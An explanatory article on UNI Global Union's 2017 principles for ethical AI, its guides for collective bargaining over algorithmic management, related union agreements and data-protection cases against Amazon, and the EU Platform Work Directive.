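# UNI Global Union's Ten Principles for Ethical AI and Its Campaign on Algorithmic Management

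## The ten principles of 2017

UNI Global Union is a global union federation, an international body of national unions in related industries. It coordinates these unions, which it calls affiliates, and does not usually bargain for individual workers. UNI began on 1 January 2000 as Union Network International and is based in Nyon, Switzerland. Its affiliates organise service workers in shops, banks, care, telecommunications, post and logistics, media, and property services. According to UNI's *Top 10 Principles for Workers' Data Privacy and Protection*, the federation reaches more than 20 million workers in over 150 countries. It has four regional organisations. The European one, UNI Europa, has its own regional secretary and represents service unions before EU institutions and employers.

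Algorithmic management is the use of software to perform or guide managers' work, such as hiring, scheduling, assigning tasks, and monitoring, evaluating and disciplining workers. For example, a warehouse system might time each worker's scans and flag the slow ones. UNI Global Union's *Algorithmic Management Guidelines for Collective Bargaining* (2024) defines it as the use of "computer-programmed procedures to coordinate work processes and outputs within an organization".

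Late in 2017 UNI published ten principles for ethical AI and told unions to write them into collective agreements and global framework agreements. A collective agreement is a contract on terms of work that a union negotiates with one or more employers, and unions usually respond to a change in working methods by negotiating one. A global framework agreement covers a multinational company's operations in many countries. UNI has more than 50 of these, including agreements with H&M, Carrefour and DHL.

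### Authorship and date

UNI issued the principles in its own name. *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, an entry in the AI tools catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reproduces the introduction, which presents UNI as the developer and names no individual. Christina Colclough is the most likely drafter. She was UNI's Director of Platform and Agency Workers, Digitalization and Trade in 2019, when UNI welcomed the OECD's own AI principles. This is an inference from her job, and UNI's text does not confirm it.

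Philip Jennings was general secretary at the time. He still held the office in the run-up to UNI's 2018 congress in Liverpool, when he signed the foreword to Blakely and Davies's report *Trade Union Responses to the Changing World of Work*. In it, he wrote that too many new companies treat labour as "a commodity, a data set to be monitored, manipulated and de-humanised". Christy Hoffman, whom the World Economic Forum's *Digital trust* describes as first deputy and then general secretary, took over in 2018.

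The best-supported date for the principles is December 2017. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, dates them to 17 December 2017, and a summary in the OECD's *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018) is dated 24 January 2018. The federation's own web page, UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is stamped "11.02.17". UNI's site appears to put the day first, since another page, UNI Global Union (2023), is stamped "25.05.23", so the stamp would mean 11 February 2017. But the text that now circulates can't date from February, because it draws on an opinion that the European Economic and Social Committee adopted on 31 May 2017 and on a news article about a paper from a July conference. In the American order, the stamp would mean 2 November, which would fit these sources. However, the page for a companion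 list, UNI Global Union's *10 Principles for Workers' Data Rights and Privacy* (2017), has the same stamp, so it may only record a batch upload.

### What UNI asked for

The fullest text is UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, a Spanish version on the website of the services union CCOO Servicios. UNI opens by warning that some workers are already losing their jobs to AI, and that automated systems could do more than half of the work people now do, faster and more efficiently. It names no study for that figure. It also acknowledges that robots could help care workers lift patients, and that only a few company agreements anywhere gave workers rights over decisions made with AI.

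Transparency comes first because, in UNI's view, nobody can check the other nine principles without it. In a transparent system, a person can discover how and why the system reached a particular decision. Users need this to trust the system, certifiers to inspect it, and investigators to reconstruct an accident. This account follows the IEEE's *General Principles*, which the engineers' association drew up for autonomous systems. UNI goes further for workers, saying they should be able to demand transparency about both the decisions and the underlying algorithms, to appeal, and to have a human review the result. It also says employers should consult workers both while a system is being developed and when it is introduced.

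UNI states that open source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for transparency. It is not sufficient because, under the definition UNI borrows from the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, an AI system's behaviour comes not only from the programmer but also from other sources, such as bodies of knowledge. If a hiring program has learned its preferences from ten years of past appointments, the published code will show how it learned but not why it rejected a given applicant. The sheer volume of published material can also obscure as much as secrecy does. Nor is open source code necessary, since an employer can disclose the factors behind a decision, their weight and the results of bias tests without publishing any code. In a negotiation, the clause therefore prevents an employer from fulfilling the duty merely by handing over code, or from citing the vendor's trade secrets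 as a reason to explain nothing.

The second principle proposes a device for making AI systems transparent, the "ethical black box". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, and Marina Jirotka, who works on human-centred computing at Oxford, had argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) that robots need the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. In Winfield's (2017) summary, the box would continuously record sensor data and the robot's internal status, so that investigators could find out why and how the robot caused an accident. UNI took its account of the robot version almost word for word from a Futurism news article, *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"*, and extended the idea to AI systems in general. It also wanted the box to hold information about the ethical considerations that designers had built in.

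The analogy is weaker in an office because an applicant who never hears back does not know that anything happened, whereas everyone knows to open the recorder after a plane crash. A useful log for management software would hold the input data, the resulting score, the program version and the name of the manager who acted on the score. UNI does not specify who keeps the log or who may read it, and in most workplaces the employer would keep it. A robot that stores everything it senses also stores the movements of the people around it, yet in its companion list UNI tells employers to collect "only the right data for the right purposes". The two demands are compatible only if someone sets limits on what the box records and for how long.

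Several of the broader principles rework the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements published in January 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Principles for AI* (Clarke, 2019) reproduces both lists. Under the Asilomar principles, AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible" and the resulting prosperity should be "shared broadly". UNI's sixth principle keeps the first phrase but changes the second to "distributed broadly and equally", a much larger claim. It also calls for state policies to narrow the digital divide. The third principle, service to people and planet, adds privacy and gender diversity to the Asilomar list of dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and asks that AI systems protect and even improve ecosystems. The fifth principle requires designers and maintainers to look for prejudice by gender, race,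 sexual orientation or age and keep the system from passing it on.

The fourth principle, human in command, has a different origin. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society. UNI's source list includes the EESC's 2017 opinion, *Artificial Intelligence*, whose rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, came from the Workers' Group. In the committee's announcement, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller described an approach in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She thought people should also decide whether, when and how to use AI. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* reports that Muller wanted the law to require a human to decide where the risk is high, perhaps with a machine's help, and to let a machine decide elsewhere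 only if a human can explain its reasons.

The term "legal persons" is the important difference between UNI's version and Muller's. In UNI's version, machines keep the legal status of tools, and legal persons keep control of them and responsibility for them. Because a company is a legal person, an employer could satisfy a strict reading of the principle without any human looking at a decision. Human review comes from the right of appeal in principle 1. UNI attaches two firmer claims to principle 4: workers should have access to, and control over, the data that AI systems generate, and a right to an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal.

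The longest principle is the seventh, on a just transition, the union term for sharing the burdens of economic change so that they do not fall on displaced workers. UNI says companies should retrain people or offer them other posts, governments should help them find new jobs, and everyone in every form of work should have social security and access to lifelong learning. UNI also suggests building into AI systems an "8798" algorithm that reflects the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. The name combines the numbers of Convention 87, on freedom of association and the right to organise, and Convention 98, on the right to organise and bargain collectively. If there is a failure, the system must shut down.

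There is barely any engineering behind the proposed check. The conventions bind states, and an employer breaks their spirit through acts such as sacking an organiser or refusing to negotiate. Few of these acts appear in a scheduling program's data. A narrower check could block the program from using union membership as an input, or test whether workers' shifts get worse after they join a union. But the second test needs a list of union members, which many workers would rightly not want their employer's software to hold. UNI does not define a failure or name anyone to certify the check, and an automatic shutdown could hurt workers if the system runs the payroll. The proposal makes more sense as a principle that labour rights take priority over keeping the software running. A contract can express that without any algorithm, by requiring the employer to suspend a system during a dispute about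 it.

UNI recommends global and regional governance bodies made up of designers, manufacturers, researchers, employers, lawyers, civil society groups and unions. These bodies would have procedures for whistleblowers and for monitoring, but UNI asks only that they be able to recommend ways to comply. It also calls for a global convention on ethical AI, which it describes as "the most viable guarantee for human survival".

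The tenth principle, "Ban AI Arms Race", is a single sentence against lethal autonomous weapons. UNI includes cyber warfare in this, which is an odd fit because most cyber attacks are neither lethal nor autonomous. A reader in 2026 will probably take the heading to mean the race between companies or countries to build ever stronger models, which the principle does not cover. The Asilomar list, UNI's model, had a separate item on competition that asked development teams to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, but UNI left it out. UNI was stricter on weapons, calling for a ban on them when the Asilomar signatories had only wanted an arms race avoided.

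### Who answers for a robot

Principle 9 bans attributing responsibility to robots. In a supermarket or a call centre, this means that a manager who dismisses someone because of a program's score cannot claim that the program made the decision.

The wording comes from Britain. In September 2010 a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and social science met at a retreat of two UK research councils, one of them the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Their *Principles of Robotics*, published online in 2011, consisted of five principles and seven broader messages. UNI cites it as "Bryson et al", after Joanna Bryson, one of several co-authors. Bryson (2016), *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, revisited the principles for their fifth anniversary, and UNI's source list includes a 2017 journal article of hers with the same title. The draft reproduced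 in Winfield's *draft ethical principles of robotics* makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents and asks that robots comply with existing law "as far as is practicable". UNI repeats that phrase, but its tenth principle omits the British exception that allowed robots designed to kill "in the interests of national security".

Policymakers in Brussels were already debating the question when UNI wrote. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) dealt with who should pay when a robot causes harm. Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files, lists among the options compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, a compensation fund for damage the insurance does not cover, and a specific legal status for robots, which became known as electronic personhood.

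The best argument for making robots legal persons is that it could help victims get compensation. Suppose a machine that learns on the job injures someone. The maker blames the training, the owner blames the maker, and the programmer points out that nobody wrote the behaviour that caused the injury. The victim may have to prove fault against each of them and may fail against all. If the robot were a legal person with money or insurance behind it, the victim would have one defendant who could pay. This argument doesn't require robots to have feelings or deserve rights, and the law already treats companies as persons for similar practical reasons.

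Opponents of legal personality for robots reply that it would shield the people who can prevent the harm. Liability makes a manufacturer careful because carelessness costs money. If the robot pays instead, and only up to the value of its fund, the maker and the owner have limited their own liability and can spend less on safety. Robohub's *Livestream committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence* (2017) anticipated conflicting views on the point in the EESC's debate of 31 May 2017, and the opinion that the committee adopted that day opposed legal personality. Muller thought the related idea of criminal liability for machines was absurd because "there will always be a natural person to pursue", as Agence Europe quoted her.

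That last argument does not fully address the Parliament's worry about civil compensation for victims who can find several people to pursue but cannot prove anything against any of them. Insurance and a fund, both on the Parliament's own list, are a better answer because they would pay the victim without making the robot a person. Personhood therefore adds little except the shield against liability. The Greens and their allies in the Parliament had proposed something similar in November 2016, in a position that Clarke also reprints. They held that responsibility stays with a person and that legislators should consider compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a victim need not prove fault.

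UNI sided with the opponents of personhood, which seems to have been the right choice on the merits. But principle 9 has no rule for assigning responsibility among the humans and companies involved. When a vendor's software scores a worker and the employer acts on the score, the vendor and the employer are both legal persons, and UNI does not settle which of them is accountable to the worker. The ethical black box would help by recording who configured the system and who relied on it.

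### The principles as demands

Clarke, an Australian consultant who collected 22 sets of AI principles, counted 11 of 50 principles for responsible AI reflected in UNI's list, the same number as in Asilomar's, more than Google's 7 and fewer than the 17 of the Greens' group. He complained that such documents "impose no actual obligations on any organisation". Unlike most of the other authors, UNI had an answer to this complaint, because it addressed its text to people who negotiate binding contracts for a living.

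Much of the list could go into a collective agreement as it stands. An employer can promise consultation before it installs a system, an explanation for a refused promotion, human review of a dismissal, access to data, a log that the union may inspect, regular tests for bias, and retraining for people whose tasks disappear. Even for these commitments, negotiators would have to add details that UNI leaves out, including a deadline for appeals, a requirement to suspend a decision during review, and a guarantee that the reviewer can overturn it. The companion list on data is closer to contract language. It requires employers to inform workers before introducing monitoring technology and to assess the effects on privacy where the risk is high. If workers suspect an infringement of privacy or dignity, they may call for a veto until the employer proves otherwise in writing and they approve. The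 tenth principle on that list says that the other nine belong in a collective agreement.

Other demands require legislatures and treaties, because no employer can ban autonomous weapons, set up a global governance body, guarantee social security to freelancers or decide whether robots have legal personality. The right to an explanation in hiring also falls partly in this group, because a collective agreement normally covers a company's employees but not the applicants it rejects.

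UNI wrote other demands in terms that neither a contract nor a statute could enforce, because there is no test for whether they have been met. Nobody could establish whether a rota program had increased human dignity or improved biodiversity, or whether the wealth that AI creates had reached humanity "equally". The "8798" check has the same problem. Freedom from bias is harder to classify because auditors can measure it, but in several ways that may conflict. A hiring tool can select men and women at the same rate and still make more mistakes about one group than the other. Until the parties specify a measure, an employer can choose one that its tool passes.

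Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) argued in *Politics by Automatic Means?* that AI ethics guidelines, with few exceptions, keep to privacy, transparency, governance and non-discrimination, and neglect AI's effects on working conditions and job quality. UNI's principles are an obvious candidate for an exception, since consultation, the appeal to a human and the just transition all come from the labour movement's own concerns. The survey of ethics guidelines lists unions and workers as the audience for UNI's principles, and the companies themselves as the audience for Microsoft's and DeepMind's principles of the same autumn.

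The criticism is still partly right. Half of UNI's headings could appear in a technology company's code of ethics, and the principles barely address what most workers under algorithmic management complain about. UNI mentions workplace monitoring and productivity tests in its introduction but offers no principle on the pace of work, targets, breaks or pay. By 2023 it had shifted its emphasis and was warning of "unrealistic productivity targets" and the damage they do to health.

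Cole, Cant and their co-author Mark Graham also worked on a replacement. *AI for Fair Work* (2022), a report for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), set out ten principles for fair work with AI. Its advisory group included members of Danish, French and Swedish unions and an ILO economist. Fairwork, the research project that led the work, consulted for a year with organisations including Uber, Microsoft, the ILO and the international federation of transport unions. It then adopted the principles as a standard for assessing AI systems in workplaces. An outside body can therefore assess an employer even where there is no union to bargain, a situation UNI's AI principles did not provide for.

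## Guides for bargaining over algorithmic management

On 1 September 2020 UNI began urging its affiliates to bargain over management software and gave them a guide, *Algorithmic Management*. Patrick Briône of the Involvement and Participation Association, a British organisation, wrote it for UNI's Professionals and Managers group. The guide covers only tools that an employer might buy, whereas the 2017 principles ranged from promotions to autonomous weapons. It advises unions to seek an "algorithmic use agreement", a collective agreement on which management algorithms an employer may use, and how.

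### The 2020 guide

Briône sorts algorithmic management tools into three kinds. Recruitment tools choose the wording and placement of job adverts, screen CVs, test candidates and sometimes score their interviews. Tools for daily decisions set shifts, approve leave and assign the next task. Performance tools track what workers do, compare it with targets, and may recommend who gets a bonus or loses a job.

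Briône thinks all three kinds can help workers as well as harm them. Scheduling software can let staff swap shifts without asking a manager. A performance tool might show that someone's punctuality slips only in the school holidays, which suggests a childcare problem that the employer could accommodate. But a system that assigns a new task within a second of the last one removes the short pauses in which people recover. And if a company dismisses the lowest-ranked workers every month, someone is always at the bottom, however hard everyone works. He concludes that tools are neither good nor bad in themselves, yet he tells unions to reject outright any software that judges candidates' trustworthiness from their faces or voices, because he thinks no science supports it.

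His ten demands begin with workers' right to know about and challenge any tool that affects them. People should keep control of decisions, and algorithms should support managers without replacing them. Employers should use publicly known criteria, explain decisions in plain language and keep records. They should also guard against bias, justify any surveillance, give workers access to their own data, share the gains fairly and draw up a "people plan" for retraining. Before any of this, employers should ask whether they need the tool.

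The demand for a human in command closes a gap in the 2017 text, which let "legal persons", including companies, keep control. Briône writes that "algorithms should advise, humans should decide", and that workers must be able to appeal to a human with authority to override the algorithm. Under such a clause, if a warehouse program recommended dismissing a worker who had missed a target for four weeks, the recommendation would have no effect until a manager adopted it and explained why. The worker could then appeal to someone who can reverse the decision.

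A manager who approves every recommendation in thirty seconds would still technically comply with a clause requiring human review. To prevent this, negotiators could require the manager to consider evidence other than the score, and could ask the employer how often managers overrule the program. They would also need to agree which decisions the clause covers, since Briône accepts that software can safely handle routine matters such as shift allocation. A workable rule would let the program grant leave requests but send every refusal to a person.

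### Conflicting definitions of fairness

Briône wants independent auditors, chosen jointly by employer and union, to check algorithms for bias. The auditors first have to know what to measure, which could be how often a hiring tool accepts unqualified men and women, how often it rejects qualified ones, or how many men and women it hires overall. He notes that for most real-world characteristics, no tool can be fair by all three measures at once.

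An employer with 90 jobs might have two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified people in group A and 30 in group B. If it hired only the 90 qualified people, it would make no mistakes, but it would hire 60 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. If the union insisted on equal hiring rates and the employer took the best 45 from each group, it would reject 15 of the 60 qualified people in group A (25 per cent) and hire no unqualified ones. In group B, it would hire all 30 qualified people and 15 of the 70 unqualified (about 21 per cent).

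Accepting a few more errors on both sides doesn't solve the problem. Let *t* be the share of qualified applicants the tool hires and *f* the share of unqualified applicants it hires, where both shares are the same in each group. The tool then hires 60*t* + 40*f* people from group A and 30*t* + 70*f* from group B. Those totals are equal only if *t* = *f*, so the tool can pass all three tests only if being qualified makes no difference to an applicant's chances, as in a lottery.

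Negotiators therefore have to choose a measure, and the better choice depends on why the groups differ. If fewer people in group B qualify because the employer requires something irrelevant to the job, the unequal hiring rate is a useful warning and the employer should drop the requirement. If the job does need a licence that fewer people in group B could afford, paying for their training would do more good than hiring them unlicensed.

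### Human and computer teams

Briône supports the demand to keep human managers by citing chess, where he says "centaur" teams of humans and computers outperform either alone. This claim had some support in 2005, when two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that was open to grandmasters using computers of their own. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and this was largely true by 2020.

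The claim also fails as a general rule outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to fall short of the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. Working together helped when humans were stronger than the AI, but when the AI was stronger, the human usually made the result worse. That second situation has become more common as models have improved.

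*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors with GPT-4 outscored doctors with conventional references but did no better than GPT-4 alone. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, and the AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers and better retention after a month. This result supports having software gather the information and a person decide, but it doesn't show that people decided better than the software would have, because the software made no hiring decisions.

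If a union relies on the chess argument, the employer can respond with a trial in which the program wins. There are better reasons to require a human decision in dismissals. A manager can find out about things missing from the data, such as a bereavement or a broken scanner, and the worker has someone to hold responsible. Briône makes the second point himself when he attacks the "information alibi", an employer's excuse that the algorithm made the decision.

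### The 2023 guide

At the launch in 2020, Alex Högback, head of Professionals and Managers, said that UNI wanted the tools to benefit "both the employee and their employer" (UNI Global Union, 2020). The tone had changed by May 2023. In a second guide, *Algorithmic Management*, UNI accused employers of using these systems to raise productivity at the expense of health, privacy and wages. It left recruitment to the earlier guide and concentrated on surveillance and the pace of work, which the 2017 principles had barely touched. UNI's main concern was the speed of work, not the algorithms themselves.

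UNI Global Union identified four legal levers that unions could already use:

- **Data protection law** lets workers ask what an employer collects and challenge monitoring that is out of proportion to its purpose.
- **Rules on rest breaks** apply even if nobody expressly forbids a break. A British bus driver won a claim because the working day left no room for a half-hour lunch. In California, a 2022 law bars warehouse quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet.
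- **Health and safety law** obliges employers to assess risks, which unions can argue include the stress of constant monitoring.
- **Duties to inform, consult or bargain** give worker representatives a say before the employer installs a system.

Some levers are much weaker than others. In January 2023, US safety inspectors reported serious violations at three Amazon warehouses, where they found work processes "designed for speed but not safety". The proposed penalties totaled $60,269, a trivial amount for a company of Amazon's size.

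UNI's recommended clauses are more detailed than the demands of 2020:

| Subject | Briône, 2020 | UNI Global Union, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | Right to know about tools and challenge them | At least 90 days' notice, with the reasons, technical details and any new productivity expectations |
| Discipline | A human decides, with a right of appeal | No discipline based solely on monitoring, except for gross misconduct or unlawful behaviour; same right of appeal |
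| Monitoring | Clearly justifiable purpose | Never continuous; for coaching or quality, not individual productivity targets |
| Emails, conversations, location | Collection only with explicit consent | No collection |
| Bias | Independent audits by jointly chosen auditors | Risk assessment by the employer, with union involvement |
| Oversight | No standing body | Joint committee or union data committee |
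| Gains | Fair share for workers | Fair share, possibly as money or shorter hours |

Removing the consent exception makes sense, since a worker who fears for their job cannot freely refuse. The clause on bias is weaker than before, because an employer assessing its own tool has a reason to find no bias. UNI presents the clauses as topics to adapt to each occupation. A delivery company, for example, could hardly operate under a complete ban on location tracking.

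### Just Eat and Amazon Alexa

Other organisations negotiated the two agreements that best illustrate the guide's advice. In Spain, federations of the union confederations CCOO and UGT signed an agreement in December 2021 with Takeaway Express Spain, which trades as Just Eat. *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, by Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues, describes it as the result of a mediation procedure. The unions could draw on that year's Riders' Law, which requires companies to tell worker representatives about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. CCOO and UGT had helped shape the law in talks with employers and the government.

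The agreement goes beyond that duty. It creates an algorithm committee with equal numbers from each side. Just Eat must inform the committee of changes to its systems, but the agreement doesn't state that the committee can veto them. The company must also explain its geolocation system to workers and provide human review of automated decisions. It must tell workers when they are talking to a chatbot, delete those conversations after three months and never use them to punish anyone.

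UNI's role in these guides is hard to trace. Briône and a UGT bargaining protocol both tell negotiators, in almost the same words, to reject "because we can" as a reason for adopting a tool. UNI Global Union dates the protocol to 2019, so if there was any borrowing, the federation may have borrowed from UGT, its affiliate.

The Berlin case involved a works council, a body elected by a company's employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. Early in 2019 the council at Amazon's Alexa office asked the company to stop using performance data in evaluations. Talks failed in May and the dispute went to an arbitration board. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors behaviour or performance, and an arbitration board can decide the matter if the two sides cannot agree. In December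 2020 Amazon signed an agreement not to use algorithmic feedback on individual workers, or to use the data in promotion or dismissal decisions. The agreement is close to what UNI later recommended to everyone, but reaching it took almost two years, even under one of Europe's strongest laws on the subject. The public evidence is thin, because UNI Global Union cites only a German summary in its own files.

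In December 2022, UNI itself signed an agreement with Teleperformance, a call-centre company with more than 410,000 employees. The agreement covers union rights, health and safety, and monitoring. It requires surveillance to be proportionate, a general standard that is more open to dispute than the specific prohibition in Berlin.

### Using data law against Amazon

UNI's best-known attempt to use data protection law also targeted Amazon. According to UNI, Amazon has monitored warehouse workers' "time off task" through their barcode scanners and has dismissed people automatically by messages sent to those scanners. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits fully automated decisions about people and lets workers require an employer to disclose what data it holds about them and why.

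In March 2022, workers in Germany, Italy, Poland, Slovakia and the United Kingdom asked Amazon for their personal data, with help from UNI and the privacy group NOYB. Amazon replied, but UNI and NOYB judged the information inadequate and thought the company had not made clear why it used the data or on what legal grounds. UNI's 2023 guide reports no ruling on the requests. Even a full reply would have been of limited use, because a worker's own records do not show how a company sets targets for everyone. The requests were more useful for gathering evidence than for changing the pace of work.

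Regulators have had more effect. Spain's data protection authority fined an Amazon subsidiary €2 million in February 2022 for unlawful use of sensitive data, after a complaint from a UGT federation. In December 2023 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million, a penalty Amazon contested. The CNIL objected, among other things, to an indicator that flagged workers who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. The French case was much closer to UNI's complaint about pace, but it did not arise from the requests of March 2022.

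In January 2023 UNI published a survey of Amazon workers by the research firm Jarrow Insights. More than half of the warehouse respondents said Amazon's production systems had harmed their health. An Australian worker explained that each break ran from the last scan before it to the first scan after it, so walking to and from the break area used up part of the time. UNI was campaigning against Amazon when it commissioned the survey, and workers with grievances may have been more likely to respond. The survey also cannot establish whether Amazon's workers fare worse than people in other warehouses, because it covered only Amazon. The US inspections are better evidence of physical danger, though they covered only three sites.

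### How much unions are bargaining

UNI Europa tried to measure how common such bargaining is with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In March 2024, UNI Europa (2024) announced that a survey of 148 union representatives in 32 countries showed 42 per cent of unions bargaining on AI. The study supports a weaker claim, because Brunnerová and colleagues based the figure on 90 answers, so it represents about 38 people, and included discussions that fell short of collective bargaining in the strict sense. One respondent chose "We bargain on this topic" for tools that no employer in the sector had yet tried to introduce.

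The respondents were also individuals, so several may have come from the same union. Of the 148, 39 were from France or Belgium. The researchers sent the survey to affiliates in 43 countries but gave no response rate, and unions already interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. Only 20 per cent of the 90 reported an agreement that dealt with AI. Of those who explained why they had none, 17 said that discussion had only just begun, 12 said that it was unnecessary or that they had other priorities, and seven said that an employer had refused.

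Brunnerová and colleagues analysed 30 agreements that mentioned AI or algorithmic management, half of them Spanish and eight German. Twenty-two covered training and 18 covered union involvement in new technology. Only three dealt with monitoring, and one with the use of AI in recruitment, work organisation or assessment, although these subjects are central to UNI's two guides. Among respondents, 68 per cent wanted to bargain over the right to overturn an automated decision, but 13 per cent were doing so.

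UNI Europa and its partners also opened a public database of clauses, with 23 agreements at its launch, according to OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements*. *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025) still gave UNI Europa's figure as 23 in October 2025. In WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), UNI Europa's Birte Dedden said a second round of research in 2025 had found many more agreements in Spain and Italy, but gave no new total. Dedden attributed the Spanish growth to a national framework that requires new agreements to address AI or digitalisation. This requirement could produce many clauses with little substance, and most of the Spanish agreements of 2023 mentioned AI only briefly or in general terms. The Italian agreements sound more useful because they name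 particular tools, such as chatbots in contact centres, and set rules for them.

Algorithmic management has spread much further than the collective agreements that cover it. WageIndicator's *AI, algorithmic management and collective bargaining in European services* (September 2026) says that 67 per cent of European employers monitor workers with AI or algorithmic management and that "almost none of it is regulated". The second claim goes too far, since the GDPR applies to all these employers, but few have negotiated specific limits with a union.

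Legal rights seem to matter most to whether bargaining succeeds. In *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) studied cases in Germany and Norway where worker representatives won restrictions. Both countries give these representatives strong rights to take part in decisions. Public pressure can sometimes substitute for law. In Texas, an organising campaign by the Communications Workers of America led Santander, a non-union bank, to stop evaluating workers mainly with software that rated their tone of voice. But a company that makes such a change without an agreement can later reverse it.

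Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Desmarais that the unions with agreements had been able to pay for outside experts, while most others could not. Rolf's *AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors*, a companion to the 2024 survey, provides some of that expertise by examining products such as Salesforce and the warehouse systems of Infor and Blue Yonder. Dedden described a divide between southern Europe and central and eastern Europe, where unions facing strikes and struggling to survive have little time for training on AI.

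Some evidence suggests that workers benefit when unions get a say. ETUC's *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive* cites OECD research in which workers more often reported good effects from AI if their employer had consulted them through a union. However, employers who consult workers may also choose better tools and treat their staff well in other ways. Jarc called enforcement "very low" even where agreements exist, because it often depends on individual workers asking management how it monitors them.

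## UNI Europa's campaign for European law

### The 2019 position paper

In November 2019, ten months before UNI published Briône's guide, UNI Europa's section for information and communications workers set out its position on AI. It favoured a "humans-in-command approach" and wanted worker representatives involved early in the introduction of a system (UNI Europa, 2019).

UNI Europa concluded that an AI system that evaluates work could lower the productivity it was supposed to raise. The system needs data about the work, so the employer measures more of what people do, and workers then concentrate on whatever is counted. For example, a technician who spends twenty minutes helping a new colleague closes fewer tickets and gets a worse score. If everyone stops helping, the team performs worse even though its scores improve. This risk gives employers their own reason to negotiate.

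The section wanted unions and employers to agree on the purpose of any data collection, keep the data to a minimum and list types of data that a company should never collect. It proposed creating a council on data and AI or extending the works council's duties, and running pilot tests with employees. Employers who sold or licensed data generated by workers would have to pass the profits on to the workers. This demand would rarely bring workers any money, because most employers use such data internally and could not easily say how much it had earned them.

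UNI Europa wanted these rules negotiated because "country-specific and sectoral contexts always matter", and it expected results to differ by country, sector and company. For example, a telecoms company needs to know which engineer is at which site, while a software company has little reason to track anyone's location. Sector-level agreements help because in many countries they cover firms where the union has few members, and because they prevent a company that limits monitoring from being undercut by a rival that does not. But these agreements are scarce in much of central and eastern Europe.

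The paper also identified a problem that bargaining alone could not solve. The GDPR makes companies document how they use personal data, but unions do not necessarily have a right to see the documents or negotiate over the purpose of that use. UNI Europa called the lack of accountability to workers as a group a "huge gap" in the regulation. Unless a law requires that accountability, an employer can avoid it indefinitely by refusing to negotiate.

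### The Platform Work Directive

In December 2021, the Commission proposed a Platform Work Directive to cover work that companies organise through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. In UNI Europa's *Reaction*, regional secretary Oliver Roethig welcomed the presumption of employment, under which a platform would have to prove that a worker is not an employee. At the time, workers had to prove their status in court, case by case. Roethig was also pleased that the proposal covered every sector, because food delivery platforms were moving into rapid grocery delivery and competing with the shops where UNI's members work.

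Roethig supported oversight of algorithms and the duty to inform workers and their representatives about them, but still called collective bargaining the best way to ensure good conditions. He invited platforms to start talks before the law took effect.

The EU adopted the directive in October 2024. By then, the rules on algorithms had become stronger, but the presumption of employment had become weaker. The Commission had proposed five criteria, any two of which would trigger the presumption, whereas the final text leaves each country to design its own test.

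A platform must now tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these systems use, and which factors count most. If an app flags a courier for late deliveries, only a human may decide to suspend or close the account. The courier must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and can request a review, to which the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. The people who oversee the system need the authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This partly addresses the problem of managers who approve every recommendation.

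The directive bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work. It also bans them from using personal data to predict whether someone will organise or bargain collectively, or to infer union membership, health or ethnic origin. These bans achieve part of what UNI wanted from its "8798" algorithm in 2017, in a form that a regulator can check.

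Platforms must consult employees' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing them. The representatives can choose an expert to help them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, which helps the many unions that cannot afford one.

Self-employed platform workers get the rights to information and review, but not the consultation rules or the protection from systems that put undue pressure on workers. The directive gives no rights to employees who do not work for platforms. Under it, a courier for a delivery app can demand written reasons for a suspension, but a supermarket employee who packs the same order cannot, even if software times every item. Nor does the directive cover bank clerks, call-centre staff or most of the other people UNI Europa represents.

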